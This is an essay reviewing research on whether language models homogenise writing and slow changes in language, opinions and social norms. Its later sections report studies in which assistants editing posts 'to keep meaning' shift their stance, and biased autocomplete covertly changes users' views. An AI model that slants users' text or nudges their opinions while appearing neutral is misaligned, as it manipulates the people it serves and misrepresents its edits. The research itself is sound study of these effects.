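The speed at which a new variant spreads depends only weakly on how many variants compete. Suppose people are trying out ten names for something new, each name has a random advantage, and the best one wins. If most advantages are small and a few are large (an exponential distribution), the winner's advantage averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.9, times the mean. With five names, it averages 2.3 times the mean, so losing half of the names would slow the winner's spread by about a fifth.

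The inference fails if people keep inventing and choosing words in settings where they rarely use models. Friends who talk or message one another could keep all ten names in use even if press releases contain only one. Models still affect speech, since Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often were spreading in unscripted conversation, but the words it rarely uses did not decline there. The inference also fails if models reduce only kinds of variety that change doesn't depend on. For example, if everyone's sentences become about the same length, writers differ less, but no word that might have spread is lost.

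### The University of Southern California study

Zhivar Sourati and nine colleagues at the University of Southern California published *The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, local news, scientific abstracts, essays, social media posts and political speeches.

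The first part of the study followed Reddit stories, local news and abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024. For each month, the researchers calculated how much texts differed on five measures of complexity, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words, and estimated how many of the texts involved a model (Maier, 2026, *When AI Polishes Your prose, Does It Strip Away Your Voice?*). According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived and kept falling as use of models grew. On Reddit and in abstracts, past use of models helped predict later variability. This link was weaker in news, perhaps because editors already enforce a common style.

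In *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (USC News, 2026), Sourati says the research found that writing became less diverse, rather than simpler. Writers who used short, plain sentences and writers who used elaborate ones began to write more alike.

The sharp initial drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. OpenAI released it on the last day of November 2022, and few people can have been writing with it in the first weeks. Suppose that models edit a share β of all texts, reduce the variance among those texts by a fraction *k*, and shift their average by *d* standard deviations. The variance of all texts together, relative to its earlier level, is then

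1 − β*k* + β(1 − β)*d*².

If models edit 5% of texts and halve the variance among them (*k* = 0.5) without shifting the average, total variance falls by only 2.5%. If they also shift the average by one standard deviation, total variance first rises as models edit more texts, and drops below its original level only once they edit more than half. It rises for the same reason that "Warmly" at first added to the variety of closings in the office.

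The estimate of model use has a weakness too. It comes from Binoculars, a program that flags text with unusually predictable wording. If writing on Reddit became more predictable for a reason other than model use, the estimate would rise just as variability fell.

The second part of the study avoids both problems. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using instructions such as "Rephrase". Every combination of model and instruction made the texts more alike. The variance in complexity fell by 21–50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), while the meaning stayed nearly the same. This is strong evidence that these models reduce variety when they rewrite whole texts, but they are now several generations old.

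The researchers also tested whether edited text still reveals its writer's traits, such as age, political affiliation and personality. They trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran them on the edited versions. Accuracy fell by six percentage points on average. The largest drop was for age, where the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the programs had not been good at guessing age even from the original texts. Some clues survived editing, such as the link between negative words and neuroticism, but pronouns became a weaker sign of extraversion.

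The programs used to infer writers' traits also tended to classify edited texts as the work of someone older, male and politically liberal. The shift in apparent age is relevant to the speed of language change because younger people often use new variants first. Replacing those variants with established ones would make the writer seem older. However, the programs may have associated formal writing with age, and the researchers measured complexity and personal traits, not whether the edits kept particular new words.

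### Essays written with and without a model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports a controlled experiment on variety. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics. They wrote one alone, one with GPT-3, a base model with only pre-training, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. With either model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten for each topic in each condition.

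Writers used the two models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions they asked for, and the models supplied about a third of the text. To compare the essays, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each one as a list of main points. An essay's similarity score was its average overlap with the other essays on the same topic in the same condition.

| | Alone | Base model | Post-trained model |
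|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct main points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the post-trained model made the essays significantly more alike, so post-training seems to have caused most of the loss of variety. The post-trained model's five suggestions also resembled one another more than the base model's did (0.20 against 0.11 on the same kind of scale). A base model also reproduces past text, but this one hardly reduced variety, so a model can be out of date without making its users write alike.

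The parts that people typed themselves were as varied with a model as without one. The essays became more alike because they contained the model's text, and the writers had not changed their own habits. If this holds more widely, people can still use all their old variants when they write or talk without help. But each writer used each model for a single essay, and Padmakumar and He warn that repeated use might have a different effect.

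Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, repeated the comparison with newer models and similar questions. They recruited people online, 247 of whom produced two usable essays, one argumentative and one creative. One group wrote alone, and a second had help from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. A third had both models at once, each with its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence. The models gave short comments and suggestions instead of continuing the text.

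Kumar and colleagues found that the similarity of ideas was 0.735 among people who wrote alone, 0.748 among those with one assistant, and 0.737 among those with two. The difference between no assistant and one is small but statistically significant, so even advice can make essays more alike. With two assistants, similarity was practically the same as with none. The evidence that a second assistant preserves variety is limited, though, because the difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The two groups also differed in both the number of models and their roles, and either could have preserved the variety. Because the study measured ideas, it doesn't show whether the wording became more uniform.

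How varied people's writing is seems to depend more on how they use a model than on whether they have one. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Those who let it generate much of the text produced essays that were very similar in content to one another and unlike anything the unaided group wrote. The 28 who used it lightly wrote essays about as varied as the unaided ones. However, people chose how much to use it, so the heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

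Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no loss of variety. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. A detector flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as machine-written, yet their essays were no more alike than those of students without AI. One likely reason is that students most often asked the chatbot to explain things, and only 29% had it draft text. Another is that all the students received the same introductory reading on their topic, which probably made even the unaided essays similar.

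### Dialects and national styles

Some writers have to change their style more than others to match a model's, and averages can hide this difference. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* describes a 2024 experiment in which 118 Indians and Americans wrote about cultural practices and values, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Indians also had to do more work than Americans to get a similar benefit from the suggestions.

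British English becomes more like American English in much the same way when models rewrite it. For *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers had models rewrite scientific abstracts and then used a program to guess each author's native language or variety of English. In one set of older abstracts, the program recognised only 11% of the British ones after rewriting. It recognised more of the American ones than before, but partly because it now labelled other people's abstracts as American. The most distinctive abstracts by Chinese authors remained recognisable.

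In both cases, variety falls because one group's usage is changing, as in the valley that gave up its own word for "potato".

In informal English, however, the loss of variety may also slow a change. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models revising personal stories expanded contractions and replaced informal phrases with standard prose, whether told to "improve" the text or merely to "rewrite" it. If written English is still moving closer to speech, as it was in the late twentieth century, these edits work against that trend.

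### The argument that models make people alike

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) combine such findings to argue that training favours frequent patterns over rare ones, that the training text overrepresents wealthy, English-speaking populations, and that post-training on human ratings narrows the output further. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models, they say, and the results influence both other people's language and the text that developers collect for the next model. The 2025 version of the article adds that voice assistants lead some users to soften their accents.

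People who never use a model may feel the effect too. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati says that if everyone around them writes a certain way, they will feel pressure to do the same because it seems more credible.

Sourati and colleagues accept that some uniformity is useful, because a shared standard makes it easier to coordinate and can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. Their main concern is that groups solve problems less well when their members think alike. They also worry about losing medical clues, since repetition and missing function words can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and an AI assistant would edit them out.

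Many experiments support the early steps of this argument, showing that models' output is less varied than human writing and that heavily edited texts converge. There is far less evidence for the later steps, in which people go on to write more alike even without a model's help. The argument is also about variety rather than speed, so it could be right even if new words spread as fast as ever.

Trott questions whether a model's output has to be less varied than the writing of many people. A million people would produce more varied writing than one person, but a model differs from one person because it has learned from far more writers than any individual has read, and different requests bring out different styles. A million people might also write quite similarly if they all used the same internet forum. Trott concludes that only measurements can settle the question, and he thinks most of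 them so far point to homogenisation.

His thought experiment shows why the choice of comparison matters. A model that writes for a million people should be compared with a million writers combined, because it replaces all of them. It also starts from a million different drafts and requests, a source of variety that one person writing alone would lack. In the USC rewriting test, which used this comparison, each model rewrote a thousand different human texts, and the output was still less varied than the originals.

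Another reply is that users can ask for something different. Trott mentions research in which giving models more context narrowed the gap in variety between their writing and people's. Sourati and colleagues answer that the gap often persists when researchers assign a model an identity or make its word choices more random, and that assigned identities can turn into stereotypes. When one model was asked for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, its answer began with a comment about possibly being unable to "visually observe" the border. Models also make mistakes with dialects. In *DialectLLM* (2026), one changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" to make a text sound Australian, although Australians say "eggplant".

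Such variety may not have to be authentic to affect how fast language changes. An Australian reader could adopt a mistaken "aubergine", for example. The number of people who ask for unusual language matters more, and people may have little reason to ask for it. Thejaswi and colleagues show mathematically that writers can conform more than is good for the group. Each writer gains from sounding clear and polished, but the benefit of a distinctive style goes partly to other people, so writers give it too little weight.

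Competition between developers could also preserve variety if their models wrote differently enough. The experiment with two assistants offers some support for this. But when Abdulhai and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays from 2021, all three models moved the essays in the same direction, towards content unlike any of the human drafts. Human revisions were smaller and went in many directions.

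Personal models are more promising, at least in theory. The two writers in the earlier example prefer a new spelling 90% and 10% of the time and give the model's usage a weight of λ = ½. If each has a personal model, and a fraction ρ of what it learns comes from its own user and the rest from everyone, Thejaswi and colleagues' equations imply that the gap between the writers settles at (1 − λ)/(1 − λρ) times its original size.

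| Share learned from the user (ρ) | Gap between the writers |
|---|---|
| 0 (one shared model) | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 53 points |
| 0.9 | 73 points |
| 1 | 80 points |

A model that learns half from its own user preserves about two-thirds of the original 80-point difference, and one that learns only from its user preserves all of it. Even the second model learns from its user's past writing. An assistant that imitates someone's old e-mails would keep that person's writing distinct from everyone else's, but it could also keep suggesting words the person used last year after they had begun to prefer new ones.

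## Social norms and values

The best-known early warnings that language models might slow social change date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and concerned norms more than vocabulary. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) pointed out that social movements create new norms partly by changing how people talk about a subject. Software built on a language model could keep repeating the older way of talking, a risk they called "value-lock". Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) developed the argument in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. In their example, people used to call a doctor or lawyer "he" by default and now say "he", "she" or "they", but a model that learned mostly from older text might keep writing "he".

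### The value lock-in argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The text that a model learns from records the norms of a particular period.
2. The model reproduces those norms in what it writes.
3. People who use the model adopt some of the norms they find there.
4. Developers don't update the model as society changes.

If all four are true, the model keeps pulling its users back towards the past, like the permanently frozen model in the earlier equations.

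Training text records past norms, but not everyone's. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men, and surveys of Wikipedia's contributors in which at most 15% were women or girls. Developers' filters can exclude more people's writing. One widely used collection excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but also pages where gay men use words such as "twink" about themselves. A model's training data may therefore lack text by people who want to change a norm, even if they wrote it long before the cutoff.

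Newer text can also change what a model learns about older events. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote and revised articles about earlier cases.

Developers now replace their language models every year or two, and the newest models' training text ended only four or five months before release. Bender and colleagues thought in 2021 that even large corporations probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing norms, which was reasonable then but is now mostly wrong. Newer training text does not guarantee newer norms, though, because post-training also shapes the values a model expresses.

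A model can also exaggerate the norms in its training text. Weidinger and colleagues note that software often generates text by always picking the most probable next word. If 60% of the training sentences about an unnamed doctor use "he", a model run this way writes "he" every time. Chat assistants usually choose words with some randomness, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

### Whose opinions models express, and from which years

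Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and tolerance. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) put 144 of the survey's questions to eight models and had each model state a percentage for every possible answer. They compared these percentages with the answers of people in 66 countries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

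GPT-5 came closest on average, with 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. It also matched Americans better than Chinese people, scoring 0.82 for China when asked in English and 0.85 when asked in Chinese. An Egyptian who adopted such a model's opinions would therefore move towards American opinion rather than towards Egypt's past. That would redirect change in Egypt and might speed it up.

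Liu and colleagues also compared the models with three rounds of the survey, the first from the mid-2000s. The models matched the most recent round best, which is evidence against the idea that models mainly express the values of earlier decades. However, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) notes that the result covers only the five countries whose opinions the models already matched well.

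Daryani and colleagues tested the timing more thoroughly. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the survey. They named only the country in some requests and added a year in others. They used the answers to place each country on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression and tolerance.

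When the request didn't specify a year, the models generally placed countries near their most recent surveyed position, but several years behind it. The surveys ended in 2023 at the latest, so the models are even further behind today's opinion. They also captured only part of the change that had happened, and showed change in countries where there had been little. They rarely reproduced reversals in a country's values.

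These reversals complicate the argument about lock-in, because Bender and colleagues assume that older norms are less inclusive. If a country has recently become more traditional, an out-of-date model represents it as more liberal than it is. Daryani and colleagues measured what models report about a country's people, which may differ from the values a model applies when it edits a message or gives advice.

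A lag of several years would probably have only a small effect by itself. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. A model that was five years out of date would have been about eight points behind. If its users had given its answers a weight of one tenth (an invented figure), they would have ended up less than one point behind, or half a year of change. A model that generates arguments for one side could have a much larger effect.

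### Experiments on users' own opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. People who saw suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of the first group said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the second.

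The table compares this result with three experiments from 2026. Where possible, it gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time if *d* is 0.2, and about 74% of the time if *d* is 0.9.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift straight afterwards | Shift two weeks later |
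|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues: suggestions for a post | 1,506 | *d* = 0.22 (for) and 0.19 (against) | not measured |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues: autocomplete for an essay | 2,582 | almost half a point out of 5 | not measured |
| Lyu and colleagues: talks about moral dilemmas | 124 | *d* = 0.90 and 0.98 | *d* = 0.53 and 0.73 |
| Teng and colleagues: talks about immoral acts | 53 | 1.3 points stricter or 0.5 more lenient, out of 9 | 1.5 points stricter or 0.7 more lenient |

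Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether biased autocomplete changes users' opinions on subjects such as standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list changed opinions less. For the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individuals change their minds. Warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

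People may be influenced even when they judge each suggestion carefully. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they considered.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied whether such effects last. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. Both groups moved towards their chatbot's principles and were still closer to them two weeks later. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's arguments about those dilemmas without changing their general principles. In a second experiment, the shift did carry over to people's evaluations of public policies.

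In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the changes in ratings, but the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness.

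In all four experiments, the researchers told the model which way to sway participants. An ordinary assistant may have much less influence. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which a German-language assistant gave students suggestions without measurable gender bias, and the students' texts showed none either.

The experiments also measured people's own opinions rather than social norms, and the two can change separately, as they did among the radio listeners in Rwanda. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) likewise argues that effects within single sessions don't show when a model's wording becomes a community norm. For the wording to become a norm, people would have to keep using it with one another and start correcting those who don't.

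### Slants in ordinary editing

Models can shift the opinion a text expresses even when told to keep its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models real social media posts on contested subjects and asked them to improve the posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. They measured how strongly each post supported or opposed its subject before and after editing. Google's small model Gemma 3 moved posts in favour of several subjects, including feminism, gun control and legal abortion, and against atheism. The other models' slants were mostly similar. LinkedIn offered a similar editing feature for more than two years before withdrawing it.

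To estimate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model in which each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, people give a weight *w* to their original opinion and the remaining 1 − *w* to the opinions in other people's posts. An assistant edits every post and changes an opinion *x* to

*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν,

where ν is the position towards which it pulls and 1 − *m* is the strength of the pull. The assistant acts like an extra neighbour with a fixed opinion, so it is a committed speaker in everyone's circle. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

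(1 − *w*)/(*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*))

times the shift from a single round of editing.

For example, suppose that the average opinion starts at 0.40, the assistant pulls posts a tenth of the way towards 0.90, and *w* is 0.3. One round of editing moves the average by 0.05. In the long run, it moves by about 0.095, nearly twice as much, because people read slanted posts, change their minds a little, and write new posts that the assistant slants again. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. These simulations used invented opinions and assumed that a fixed share of users let the assistant edit everything they posted.

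As with "sofa" and "couch", such a slant slows change if opinion is moving against it and speeds change up if opinion is moving the same way.

### The feedback loop and its threshold

Weidinger and colleagues recommended updating models continually so that they would not preserve old values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that updating can also lock values in. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them with apparent authority. People then become more confident in those opinions, and the next model learns from what they write. People and models both update on each other's agreement as if it were independent evidence, although much of it repeats opinions they had already expressed.

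In their mathematical version, one language model and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making new observations with random errors. The model combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and each user combines their own observations with the model's answer, which gets a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The users don't realise that the answer already includes what they told the model earlier, so they count their old evidence again.

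Each time a piece of evidence passes from the users to the model and back, its total weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this product is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the right number. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong number.

Suppose there are 100 users. If both weights are 0.09, the product of the weights and the number of users is 0.81, and after 20 round trips an old observation has almost no extra weight. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 round trips the old observation counts about 45 times. New observations then can't match the weight of the old ones, which keeps growing.

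With a billion users, even tiny weights would satisfy the condition, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the model gives all its users together a fixed weight *c*, however many there are, then λ₁ is *c*/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes *c*λ₂ > 1, which doesn't depend on the number of users. Lock-in then requires at least one side to give the other more weight than itself, which is a much stronger assumption.

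The theory is also about factual beliefs. It concerns an unknown number whose true value never changes, whereas a norm has no such value and may shift with people's circumstances. The mechanism could still slow a change in norms, because new experiences would have little influence compared with accumulated old opinions. The mathematics doesn't show how often this happens.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate a trusted authority and 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people read the summary and revised their own. On each of the four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier began on both sides, and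 after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

The simulation shows that the loop can make opinions uniform, but its set-up favoured that result. The simulated people had instructions to trust the authority, didn't talk to one another, and received no new evidence. They also all ran on the same language model, which may have had its own leaning on each topic.

### Drops in diversity in chat logs

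Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a website offering free access to OpenAI's models. Software extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general subjects near the root and specific ones on the branches. The researchers selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their measure of diversity is 1 if randomly chosen concepts are unrelated and 0 if all are identical.

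If there is a feedback loop between users and models, diversity should fall faster after the release of a new version trained on more recent user data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. Over the whole period, though, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between individuals, languages and dates. After version changes, diversity was lower on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07). They call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

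Several other explanations are possible. The mix of users or tasks may have changed, for example if people moved demanding work from one model to another. Some "users" were programs that sent nearly identical requests. The researchers removed the most obvious cases, but others may remain. One new version dates from June 2023, near the end of the school year in many countries, when students have fewer essays to write.

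A new version of a model can also change conversations even if it learned nothing from users. If it answers more fully, people ask fewer follow-up questions. If it refuses more requests about politics or religion, people may stop making them. OpenAI listed the same training cutoff, September 2021, for all the GPT-3.5 versions in the data, so any newer opinions could have entered those models only through post-training. To separate these explanations, a developer could randomly assign users to the new or old version and compare what they write.

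Even a confirmed drop would show only that people bring a narrower range of subjects to chatbots. Someone who asks about fewer moral questions may not have changed their view on any of them, and people can discuss fewer subjects while quickly changing their views on the ones they still discuss.

### Gender-inclusive language

Reforms of gendered language are a good test of the argument because the forms involved differ in age and acceptance. English speakers have used "they" for an unknown person for centuries, as in "someone left their umbrella". Its use for a particular non-binary person, as in "Alex said they would come", became common much more recently. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "they" its word of the year for 2019. Newer pronouns such as "xe" remain rare.

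Older language software handled recent pronoun forms badly. Weidinger and colleagues describe programs that identified which words referred to the same person and typically assumed that "Max" had to be "he" or "she". In 2023, Tamanna Hossain, Sunipa Dev and Sameer Singh gave language models a person's pronouns and then had them fill in a missing one. The models were right about a third of the time for "they" and less than a tenth of the time for newer pronouns. Examples in the prompt improved the results. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are poor evidence about today's assistants. But accuracy was lower for the newer pronouns, as one would expect if models handle rare forms worst, and a form that a model can't use correctly will disappear from the texts it edits.

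Gender-neutral writing is harder in German than in English because most German nouns for people have a gender. "Lehrer" means male teachers, or teachers in general. Writers who want to include women can use "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer", and those who also want to include non-binary people often write "Lehrer\*innen" or "Lehrer:innen". "Lehrende" ("those who teach") is neutral. The council responsible for German spelling has declined to make the asterisk and colon part of the standard. In 2024, Manuel Lardelli, Giuseppe Attanasio and Anne Lauscher tested systems that translate English into German and found that most produced mainly masculine forms and rarely neutral ones. Such a system would usually translate "teachers" with the masculine form, even if the author of the English text preferred a more inclusive one.

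This kind of resistance is easy to overcome deliberately. Hanover's city administration adopted inclusive forms with an asterisk in 2019, while Bavaria banned them in its schools and public authorities in 2024. One line of instructions could make an assistant in Hanover use these forms in all correspondence, or make one in a Bavarian ministry remove them. Amato and colleagues fitted an equation to Spanish spelling reforms in which about a fifth of writers followed the academy each year. Software that applies a rule automatically could bring that share close to 100% for the texts it handles, whether the rule supports a reform or opposes it.

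*Contaminated Collaboration* cites research by Baumler and Daumé in which people who wrote stories with a model kept to gender stereotypes even when the model suggested words that went against them. Users' own habits may thus preserve an old norm even if a model doesn't reinforce it, just as people's memory of past usage can in the tipping models.

These results suggest that models underuse the rarest forms by default, use them when instructed to, and promote them only if someone decides they should. Researchers could test the defaults of current assistants by requesting thousands of German texts about teachers, doctors and students, and comparing the forms used with those in newspapers from the same month. They could also ask for corrections to texts containing "Lehrer\*innen" and count how often the assistants keep the asterisk.

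### Values that developers choose

The strongest reply to the lock-in argument is that the values in a model's output are no longer a simple by-product of old text, because developers write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within limits set by the company. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says that a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views, and it asks for balanced perspectives. A company can revise such a document within days if a norm changes. It can also adopt a norm before most of the public does, as the writers of Brazilian soap operas did with small families.

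After revising the document, the company still has to train a model on the new rules. The instructions that accompany each request are faster to change and can have a strong effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X in which Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, adds context to users' posts. They gave Grok 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. Grok's comments supported the writer's position more often when the post opposed abortion. X's instructions contained four guidelines, one of which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a company can change the slant of a widely used feature by editing a sentence.

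On this view, the greater danger is that a few companies decide which norms to promote, rather than that models preserve the norms of 2021. Companies can change a model's rules overnight, but they could also keep them for 20 years and entrench one set of norms. The experiments on autocomplete suggest that most users would not notice.

Competition between companies offers some protection if their assistants differ, since users who dislike one assistant's values can switch to another. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar slants in models from five families, perhaps because their training text overlaps. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 matched the opinions of similar sets of countries, although they come from rival companies in China and the United States.

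Published rules also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. The models that slanted people's posts had explicit instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal the slant. The models expressed a positive view of atheism when asked directly but tended to make users' posts more negative about it. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law probably allows such slants, because a bias in the wording of someone's post is unlikely to count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. People can read a published rule and object to it, but they can detect a slant like this only by comparing thousands of posts before and after editing.
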